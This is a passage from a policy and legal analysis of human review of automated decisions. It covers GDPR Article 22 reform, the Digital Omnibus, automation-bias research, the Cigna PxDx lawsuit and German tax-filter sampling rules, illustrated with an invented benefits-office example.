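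An agency like the one deciding the care worker's claim has no contract with her. Consent is also a weak basis, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and someone who needs the money can hardly refuse. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises it to let software turn down claims with no officer involved, and a decision by the head of service is not enough.

The claimant's safeguards also depend on which exception applies. For decisions under a contract or with consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 does not list them, so two countries could both comply even if only one lets the care worker talk to an officer. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive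 information, so a disability benefit is harder to automate than one that depends only on wages.

If an officer really examines a claim, the decision is not solely automated and the agency needs no exception. This test applies to each decision separately. Suppose officers in the example office examine 20,000 of its 100,000 decisions and the software issues the rest (the figures are again invented). The office needs an exception for the other 80,000, however carefully its officers check the 20,000. Having a team supervise the system as a whole does not remove that need. Neither does a right of appeal, which may supply a safeguard but leaves the first decision solely automated.

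Article 22 is worded as a right, which could mean that software may decide until somebody objects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions. On that reading, an organisation must qualify for an exception before its software decides anything, and the rule protects claimants who never complain. An agency that sends automated refusals could not then comply just by offering human review on request, though that offer would be enough if Article 22 were only a right to be invoked.

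### Advice that works as a decision

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so an organisation might try to avoid it by calling the software's output a recommendation and having a person sign it. The Court of Justice of the EU largely ruled this out in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), where it treated a credit score itself as the decision because the lender relied heavily on it.

The same reasoning applies to an agency that keeps its officers but gives them less to do. If it cuts the time for each file so much that officers stop opening payslips and accept the total on the screen, its decisions may count as automated, even though the manual still requires an officer's approval. Whether human involvement is meaningful depends on what the officers do with the software's output, so the agency needs evidence of this practice before and after any change.

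A reform can also undermine review by changing the software. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), on the screening of air passengers' data, the Court of Justice limited the technology itself to keep human review possible, partly out of concern about self-learning systems. The French Constitutional Council also set limits on the technology in decision 2018-765 DC. The officer in the care worker's case can find the mistake because the rule is fixed and she can compare it with the payslips. If self-learning software kept adjusting its own criteria, she might be unable to tell which criteria had produced the refusal, let alone whether they were lawful. An agency that buys a more accurate but less intelligible system may therefore leave its reviewers unable to check decisions.

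Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and revisit the assessment when the risk changes. Removing reviewers from a benefits system will normally change the risk, so the organisation would need to revisit its assessment before removing them. The assessment is a sensible place to record what the reviewers did and how that will now be done. EU governments support a single EU-wide list of high-risk activities and common templates for these assessments, according to SCL, a British association for technology law.

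### The Commission's proposal and the case for it

The Commission published its amendments on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), a guide by the law firm William Fry. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later marked-up draft, shows the Commission's intentions for Article 22. It contains the Commission's version of recital 38 alongside changes by the national governments, which negotiate and vote on EU laws in the Council. A recital is an introductory paragraph of an EU law that courts use to interpret the articles but that cannot override them.

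The Commission wanted to clarify that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met", and to settle when such a decision is necessary for a contract. On a strict reading, software is almost never necessary for a loan, because a bank employee could decide the application. Under the Commission's version, an organisation could leave a decision to software even if a person could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive. This condition compares automated methods only with each other, so a lender would not have to show why a person couldn't make the decision.

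There is a reasonable case for this. If the possibility of a human decision defeats the contract exception, the exception is close to useless, and it is hard to believe that the legislature intended that. The Commission's stated aims are legal certainty and lower compliance costs. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that data protection regulators made reform necessary through their "maximalist readings" of the law. Green's survey also gives some support. If reviewers mostly accept what the software produces, a lender that employs them to satisfy Article 22 is paying for something that does little for applicants.

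EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa makes much the same complaint. Even if the conditions stay the same, the change would matter in doubtful cases, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to read a permission that way.

The change to the contract exception has more obvious consequences. Under the strict reading, a lender usually has to involve a person before it refuses someone, whereas under the Commission's reading the software may refuse first and the applicant has to ask for a person afterwards. In Baum and Laux's terms, this replaces a gate with a switch that the applicant has to operate. Employers could benefit as well as lenders, since a job application is a step towards a contract. The care worker's agency would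 gain nothing, because it has no contract with her and would still need a law to authorise its automated refusals.

Green's work does not settle this dispute, because he criticised both review on request and token approval. A lender that relies on requests would need other evidence that wrongly refused applicants ask for human review and that the reviewer corrects the mistake.

The Commission offered little evidence of the likely effects of its changes on people. In *AI* (2026), noyb, an Austrian privacy group founded by Maximillian Schrems, objects that the Commission presented the changes as minor, chose a fast-track procedure and did not assess their effect on fundamental rights. noyb is campaigning against the package mainly because of a clause that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. That clause concerns the legal basis for processing data, not whether software alone may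 make decisions about someone. An organisation that could lawfully train a model on its customers' records would still have to satisfy Article 22 before letting the model refuse them.

### What the national governments did with it

The governments initially rejected the change to Article 22. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that this draft deleted the Commission's plan to allow fully automated decisions in certain circumstances and kept them forbidden. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the structure of Article 22.

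In the draft of 21 May, Recital 38 again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except under specific conditions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also noted this change. But the recital kept the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation could leave a decision to software even though a person could have made it.

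The governments went back to the language of a right but kept, at least in the recital, the change that would matter most to a lender. Barczentewicz criticised this general approach in June. He thinks the Council was moving the reform from the articles into recitals and leaving more to the regulators he blames for the problem. Defenders of a strict Article 22 also have reason to dislike the approach, because a recital can change how judges read "necessary" even when the article stays the same. A lender would not know how far it could rely on the new reading until regulators and courts had applied it.

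The May draft also dealt with two rules that affect whether people can use human review. One is an organisation's duty to tell people how it uses their data. The governments were willing to relax this duty for simple, low-risk relationships, such as a craftsman's with his clients, but not for employment or dealings with public authorities, so a benefits agency would still have to inform its claimants.

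The other rule is the right of access, which lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them. The Commission wanted to treat it as abuse when someone uses this right for purposes other than protecting their data. That could have hurt the care worker if she requested her file to find out why the total was so high. The file would show that the software had counted two months' wages in April, but an agency could have objected that she wanted it for a benefits appeal. The governments narrowed the proposal to requests made with an abusive intention, which the organisation has to demonstrate. Their examples include sending large numbers of near-identical requests solely to cause harm, and deliberately burdening a public authority. An ordinary claimant looking for evidence should be safe under that wording. An advice centre that files hundreds of similar requests after a software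 fault might have to explain itself, even though it would be trying to help its clients.

The governments were due to settle their position at the end of June, but postponed the decision after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech trade association. They agreed on a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Reports conflict on how Germany voted. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, while noyb lists Germany among the supporters.

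SCL's summary of the October position covers cookies, data breaches, scientific research and several other subjects, but not automated decisions. Article 22 may still have changed. The May draft put its point about contracts in a recital, which a short summary could easily leave out. A lawyer advising a lender should compare Article 22 and recital 38 in the approved text, document ST 14756/26, with the May draft.

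The approved text is only a negotiating position. Rudl expects the Parliament to adopt its own in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate with the Commission. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, while centre-left members have so far defended the current law and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Organisations must follow Article 22 as it stands until an agreed text takes effect. A lender that reorganises its review now around the Commission's reading of "necessary" risks having to reverse the change, and should at least keep the staff and procedures to do so.

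### The AI Act's later deadlines

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act sets out what the people overseeing the system must be able to do (Article 14) and the duties of organisations that use it (Article 26). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 to a reform postponing the obligations for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

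The postponement gives an agency with a high-risk system more time to prepare for the AI Act, but the agency already needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for every significant decision that it leaves to software.

Complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. A well-trained team that monitors the software and can switch it off does not make the care worker's refusal any less automated under Article 22. Officers who examine every claim properly may take the agency's decisions outside Article 22 even if no one monitors the system as a whole. An agency that merges the two jobs to save money should check that the new post has the time and powers for both.

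### Permission, requests and sole reliance

The UK has already gone further than the EU governments seem willing to go. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on automated decisions with permission, subject to safeguards. Instead of first asking whether it may automate a decision, an organisation can now usually assume that it may and concentrate on whether its safeguards work. This is an advantage if the safeguards are strong and people use them. If few people do, most wrong decisions will stand, because nothing else in the arrangement requires a person to look at them.

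In the United States, some state laws require a person to make the final decision, some provide review on request, and others forbid an organisation to rely solely on software. The table applies these wordings by analogy to the care worker's claim.

| Wording | When a person acts | Effect on the care worker | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | Before any result goes out | She gets no refusal until an officer decides | The officer accepts the total without opening the payslips |
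| Review on request | After the result, if she asks | The refusal stands unless she contests it | She does not realise that the total is wrong |
| No sole reliance on software | Possibly never, depending on how a court reads the rule | The agency must weigh something besides the software's result | The extra material repeats the same bank data |

Requiring a person to make the final decision does the most for people who would never complain, but it is also the most expensive option. Review on request costs less and has much the same strengths and weaknesses as an appeal.

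The ban on sole reliance is the hardest to interpret, because it does not necessarily require a person. The agency might comply by checking the software's total against the employer's payroll records. In the care worker's case, this could work better than review by a hurried officer, since the payroll would show that she earned the two payments in different months. But if the payroll records were also wrong, she would still need someone who could look at her payslips and change the decision.

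## What a reviewer needs in order to catch errors

Before changing a review, an agency needs to know what the review achieves now, because an officer with full power to correct refusals may still uphold most of the wrong ones. For decades, researchers have studied people who monitor machines, and their findings explain much of how this happens.

### How a wrong refusal gets past an officer

The care worker's payslips are not on the summary screen, so the officer has to suspect a mistake before she can find the evidence for it. A summary produced by the software leaves out whatever the software did not use, which may be the information a reviewer needs to catch an error.

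Adding an explanation may not help reviewers catch errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. In the benefits office, a true explanation such as "April deposits exceed the limit" would probably make the officer less likely to open the payslips.

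Automation bias may keep her from reading the payslips even when they are on her screen. She has seen the software add up thousands of bank statements correctly, and accepting its total saves effort. Experience offers limited protection. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and wrong suggestions made both junior and senior radiologists less accurate. Trusting the software is also usually reasonable. In the example office, whose figures are all invented, an officer who approves every file without looking is right 97 times in 100.

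People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The tools were equally hard to spot in each case, but people who seldom found one gave up the search sooner.

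In later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and other colleagues found that when targets were rare, people mainly became more willing to answer "nothing there", which produced more misses but fewer false alarms. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep looking. Benefits officers seldom get such feedback, because a claimant who accepts a wrong refusal never tells them. Airports provide it by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images, and an agency can use the same idea to measure its own review. Reading a claim is different from searching a picture, so Wolfe's percentages don't transfer to an office. But an officer who finds a real error in only one file out of 33 could easily lose the habit of looking.

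Lack of time makes all of this worse, because an officer who can't compare every payslip with every deposit looks closely only where something seems odd.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The grader was o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches were to look for the kinds of answer on which the model gave undeserved points, to concentrate on borderline grades, or to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to check. The last approach is understandable, but it probably directs attention to the answers that are easiest to grade correctly. The workshops were qualitative and did not measure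 what share of the errors participants caught.

### Advice from fair and biased systems

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), for several years the best summary of how people perform with AI, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between options, as a benefits officer does. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI tended to help, but when the AI alone was better, adding people tended to make the results worse.

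All the systems in those experiments are now old, so the average is mostly of historical interest. But the pattern behind it suggests that reviewers add most when they can do something the software can't, and that a review which helped with weak software may do harm once the software improves.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

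About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both advised groups how their system treated gender and nationality.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias based on nationality. Having a person make the final choice therefore did not stop the software's bias from affecting applicants, even though the researchers had warned about it.

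The professionals also ignored much of the advice. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are separate faults, and an agency can have both. The first lowers the catch rate, and the second raises the wrongful-change rate. Training that only tells officers to be more sceptical may reduce the first and increase the second. In interviews after the experiment, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's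 interests before their own view of fairness, so an employer can't rely on individual conscience to correct a bias that the organisation seems to want.

A more recent experiment at the University of Washington, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues report that participants chose evenly among racial groups when they had neutral advice or none. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. People do not defer to software at a single rate, and the difference from the Joint Research Centre's result may come from the task, the participants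 or how the advice looked.

The Washington team simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were. Neither that experiment nor the grading workshops measured how often reviewers catch the mistakes of the strongest models of 2026. If those models make fewer and more plausible mistakes, catching them should be harder. An agency will have to test this on its own files.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

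The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated these scores for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even for very high scores, where the default was to investigate and a supervisor had to approve any exception.

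The most important difference from the hiring experiments is probably what the staff knew. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the generic system the same facts that the professionals saw. The professionals advised by the fair system saw two facts that system lacked, gender and nationality, but were not supposed to use them. The professionals therefore had little basis for a good correction.

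Other differences may also have mattered. The county had staff who had screened calls before the software arrived and so knew how to decide without it. The score was also one piece of information about a family, whereas the officer reviewing the care worker's claim receives a finished refusal. The study observed real work rather than assigning staff to different conditions, so it can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that staff caught every wrong score. But it is evidence against the view that people always defer to machines, and it suggests giving the benefits officer the payslips and a chance to hear from the claimant before deciding.

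### Five conditions, and how to tell that one is missing

The EDPS takes its conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have the means to intervene, enough information to judge the result, the freedom to act on that judgment, and intentions that fit the role. Information, time, competence, authority and freedom from penalty are more practical conditions to check when redesigning a job, since an employer controls all five.

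The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a follow-up for the EU's own institutions, turns the general advice into things an organisation can check. These include whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, whether their job description explicitly allows overrides, and whether they can halt the whole system without reprisal. The table applies the five conditions to the benefits office. The warning signs are suggestions for where to look, and none is proof by itself.

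| Condition | What the officer needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The payslips, and the rule and data behind the total | Officers correct only mistakes that are visible on the summary screen |
| Time | A workload that leaves room for difficult files | Complicated files take no longer than simple ones |
| Competence | Knowledge of the income rule and of how the software usually fails | Officers cannot decide test files correctly when the software is switched off |
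| Authority | A correction that takes effect | Managers routinely reverse corrections or leave them waiting |
| Freedom from penalty | No cost to her for disagreeing | Officers privately describe errors that they saw and let through |

Poland's employment service lacked several of these conditions. The EDPS reports that between 2014 and 2019 the service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australian aged care, the government openly removed assessors' power to override the software.

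Penalties for disagreeing with software, such as losing a bonus or a job, can stop reviewers from correcting it as effectively as a ban, even when their job descriptions allow corrections, and are harder to see from outside. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper check. In American health insurance, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents from the company naviHealth that set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length an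 algorithm had predicted. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline.

The checklist is useful for finding gaps, but the EDPS presents it as a self-assessment rather than a test of legal compliance, and an agency could tick most of it without catching many errors. Training courses and workload limits are easier to document than good decisions. The EDPS suggests measuring the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, among other things, but only the first comes close to measuring what the review achieves. The EDPS also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should fix it before using it. Here, that means repairing the income calculation rather than relying on the officer to correct its results.

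### Judging the case before seeing the answer

One way to reduce automation bias is to have the officer record her own judgment before she sees the software's. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage doctors to work in this order. In the care worker's case, the officer would have to read the payslips to reach an answer, and would be surprised when the software disagreed with her.

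The record of officers' first answers also gives the agency direct evidence of automation bias if officers often change a correct answer to match the system's wrong one. If they keep overruling correct results, the record shows the opposite problem. Without the first answers, the log would contain only approvals and overrides.

This method is slow because the officer has to do most of the work that the agency bought the software to avoid. If a full independent judgment takes six minutes instead of two, the example office would need 10,000 hours a year for 100,000 files instead of about 3,300. The method can also make people stick with their first answer when the machine is right, especially if they already distrust it. The method therefore suits decisions that are serious, not urgent, and open to real doubt.

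It would take less work for the officer to enter one important fact rather than a whole decision. Before the total appears, the officer could enter the month in which the claimant earned each payment. For the care worker, the two entries would show that the wages were earned in March and April. This works only if the office already suspects that pay dates cause errors, and the officer would still miss an unfamiliar fault.

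### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna is defending a lawsuit over a claims process that its critics describe as review in name only. The process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the treatment on a claim matches the patient's diagnosis code under Cigna's coverage policy. If it does not, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can approve a denial. In 2023 ProPublica, citing company documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats the figures). At that rate, all the denials would have taken about 100 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that one doctor rejected 60,000 claims in a single month, which would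 take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors were confirming results in batches, and their approval had no more effect on individual errors than the officer's clicking without reading.

Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims and that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing a denial. Cigna says they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It adds that patients received reasons and could appeal, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if new information showed the treatment was necessary.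 Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little for judging the review. Cigna's point about its policies is stronger. If a published policy settles which diagnoses justify a test, comparing two codes is like reading the grid in *Heckler*, and a doctor may add little to that step. But a code can be wrong or omit something important about the patient, and a doctor who sees only the codes won't notice. By Cigna's account, the information needed to approve such a claim may arrive only on appeal. Axios reports that customers who appealed succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. This suggests that the appeal stage supplied something the first review lacked, although, as in *Mathews*, it doesn't tell us the overall error rate.

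The plaintiffs claim that their Cigna insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that California law reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed doctors. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). It also removed three plaintiffs from the surviving claims because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they had offered none in reply. As Courthouse News points out, a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible.

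Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). On 30 October, a group of Cigna members asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The report's opening does not name the case, but the subject and date fit this one. Cigna's reply is due in January 2027 under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which needed the judge's approval. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether the process was lawful.

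An agency can learn a good deal about its own review by checking its logs for how long officers keep each file open, which documents they open, and whether anyone ever refuses to approve a result. This takes far less work than producing documents on the scale that Cigna has, which has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages so far.

### What two minutes a file achieves

The first calculation for the example office assumed that its officers caught 60 per cent of wrong decisions and spoiled 1 per cent of right ones. Suppose the office now tests them and gets a less flattering result. (These figures are invented too.) The officers spend two minutes on each of the 100,000 decisions, with a catch rate of 30 per cent and a wrongful-change rate of 0.5 per cent. Over a year:

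- they correct 3,000 × 0.30 = 900 wrong decisions;
- they spoil 97,000 × 0.005 = 485 right ones;
- 3,000 − 900 + 485 = 2,585 decisions are wrong at the end.

The review takes about 3,333 hours and results in 415 fewer wrong decisions than using the software alone, or one fewer for every eight hours of work. An officer who handles 30 files an hour gets a file with a wrong decision roughly once an hour and corrects one about every four hours.

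The result also depends on the software. With a catch rate *c* and a wrongful-change rate *w*, review reduces the number of errors only if the software's own error rate is above

*w* ÷ (*c* + *w*),

which for these officers is 0.005 ÷ 0.305, or about 1.6 per cent. If the office bought software that was wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the same officers would correct 300 decisions and spoil 495. The office would end the year with 1,195 wrong decisions, compared with 1,000 if it had left the software alone. In practice the two rates would probably change as well. Wolfe's experiments suggest that when errors become rarer, people both miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, so the office would have to measure again after any major update.

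For now, a proposed reform has to beat 2,585. The office also needs to know whether the 900 errors its officers correct include cases like the care worker's or are mostly typing mistakes that show on the summary screen.

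## Reviewing some cases instead of all

Spending two minutes on each of the example office's 100,000 decisions takes 200,000 minutes a year. If officers spent 18 minutes on each file instead, they could open the payslips, compare the dates and telephone the claimant, but they could review only about 11,000 files in the same total time. The benefit of these longer reviews depends on how the office chooses the files.

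### Triage, deferral and random sampling

In triage, someone writes rules or trains a model to flag the kinds of case in which errors tend to occur, and officers review the cases with the highest risk. The income-tax filter in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, for example, flags items that a taxpayer declares for the first time and figures that differ sharply from the previous year's, according to the state audit office's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020). Triage can catch an error even when the deciding software reports no uncertainty, but only if someone has noticed that similar cases go wrong. Once an office knows that late wages cause errors, it can flag every claimant with two wage payments in one month, but until then it has no reason to flag the care worker's file.

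Which cases get reviewed also depends on whose losses count as risk. The German filter screens for the risk of lost tax. A benefits filter built the same way would pick out claims that the agency might overpay but miss claimants it wrongly refused, because they cost the agency nothing.

Deferral relies on the deciding software's own uncertainty. The software gives each result a probability *p* of being right, and the office sets a threshold *t*:

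- if *p* is at least *t*, the software issues the decision;
- if *p* is below *t*, the case goes to an officer.

On average, reviewing a case removes (1 − *p*) × catch rate errors and adds *p* × wrongful-change rate. With a catch rate of 75 per cent and a wrongful-change rate of 0.5 per cent, officers have to review about 14 cases to reduce errors by one when *p* is 0.90, and about 390 when it is 0.99. The office therefore starts with the least certain cases and sets the threshold *t* where staff time runs out. It can set a higher threshold for refusals than for payments, because mistaken refusals usually do more harm.

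All of this depends on *p*. The software that refused the care worker added up her deposits correctly, so it may give the refusal a probability of 0.99 or more. A threshold high enough to send her case to an officer would send nearly every other case too. Probabilities that are accurate on average aren't enough either. If the software is right in 99 of every 100 cases to which it gives 0.99, the errors may still all involve claimants with late-paying employers.

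Random sampling gives every case the same chance of review. It can therefore reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, and it lets an office estimate how many errors there are. But it does very little for individual claimants. If an office samples 1 per cent of its files, each claimant has a 99 per cent chance that nobody will read hers.

### Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code

German tax offices combine triage with sampling. If the filter finds nothing to check, an office can issue an income-tax assessment without any official reading the return. In Baden-Württemberg, the share of income-tax cases processed automatically rose from 12.6 per cent in 2022 to 15.9 per cent in 2024, according to the state finance ministry's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). It reached 18 per cent in 2025, according to a government answer published by the state parliament.

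Since a reform in 2016, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has set minimum conditions for these filters. In the English translation on the legal database juris, they are:

- the system must select a sufficient number of cases at random for comprehensive review by officials;
- officials must review the cases that the system flags;
- officials must be able to select cases for comprehensive review themselves;
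- the authorities must check regularly whether the system is fulfilling its objectives.

Reviewing randomly selected cases shows the office what the filter misses. Officers who see only flagged cases find errors only among those cases, and the results then seem to confirm that errors occur nowhere else. The government's explanation of the bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/7457*, lists testing the filter as one purpose of the random cases.

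The duty to review flagged cases prevents the flag from becoming a formality. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Jahresbericht 2025 Beitrag Nr. 13* (2025) describes seven cases, found by auditors, in which tax offices had counted the same losses twice although the system had correctly flagged the problem. Under the government's explanation, the reviewer must also be an official with authority over tax decisions, not an assistant, and must investigate as far as the individual case requires.

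If officials can pick cases themselves, a case can reach a person without being selected by the filter. An officer who learns that a large local employer pays late can pull the files of its staff without waiting for a new rule. But she could also use this power to pursue someone she dislikes. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, argued in its 2016 statement to parliament that a common filter could prevent such arbitrary treatment, and that officials should depart from its recommendations only for good reason. Requiring officers to record why they picked a case would address this risk while letting them keep the power.

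Regular checks prevent an office from relying on a filter after the law, the economy or people's behaviour has changed. Outsiders can do little of this checking, because section 88(5) forbids publishing the filter's details if doing so could endanger lawful and consistent taxation. The government wanted this secrecy to stop taxpayers from tailoring their returns to the filter. Courts, auditors and parliaments can still see the details in confidence. The Chaos Computer Club wanted as little as possible kept secret, since tax offices have to keep working even if the criteria leak.

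The section does not define "sufficient" or "comprehensive". Before the bill passed, the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2016), asked for more precise rules on checking the filters. Rhineland-Palatinate first sampled 3 per cent of cases and then cut the rate to 2 per cent, in line with the other states. When its auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments, they found defects in 60 per cent. These included failures to clarify the facts as well as wrong amounts, so the figure is not an error rate. Officials had made inquiries in only one case in five, and they had reviewed the randomly selected cases no more broadly or deeply than ordinary flagged cases.

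These defects also weakened the regular checks, because the national working groups that evaluate the filter relied mostly on random cases. The state tax administration replied that officials had handled most of the cases before new training, and that they were now changing more assessments. Bavaria had similar trouble. In June 2023 a committee of its parliament asked the government for concrete measures to improve the handling of random cases, according to the state audit office (ORH) in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) and a follow-up.

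Reviewing only some cases, as section 88(5) allows, suits tax better than benefits. When a tax office accepts a return as filed, the taxpayer gets the result they asked for, and a missed error usually costs the state. In the Rhineland-Palatinate sample, officials had set taxes more than €184,000 too low and almost €9,000 too high. But if nobody reviews a wrong refusal of benefits, the claimant bears the cost.

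The four conditions don't guarantee anyone a hearing either. The German parliament's research service explains in *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) that a tax office should normally let people comment before it departs from their return to their disadvantage. But it should skip this step when it replaces their figures with data that employers or other bodies have to report electronically. A benefits agency with the same exception could overrule the care worker based on her bank data without asking her. An agency that copies section 88(5) therefore needs to add a way for claimants to be heard.

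### The same budget on fewer files

Suppose the example office, whose figures are all invented, keeps its 200,000 minutes of review. It buys a triage system that flags 10,000 cases containing 60 per cent of the errors, and officers spend 18 minutes on each. They also spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 cases drawn at random from the other 90,000. In both groups, their catch rate is 75 per cent and their wrongful-change rate is 0.5 per cent.

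| Group | Cases | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 41 | 491 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Not reviewed | 89,000 | 1,187 | 0 | 0 | 1,187 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,360 | 46 | 1,686 |

With the same staff time, the office now corrects about 1,360 errors instead of 900, and ends the year with about 1,690 wrong decisions instead of 2,585. This is a large improvement if officers are that much better with 18 minutes.

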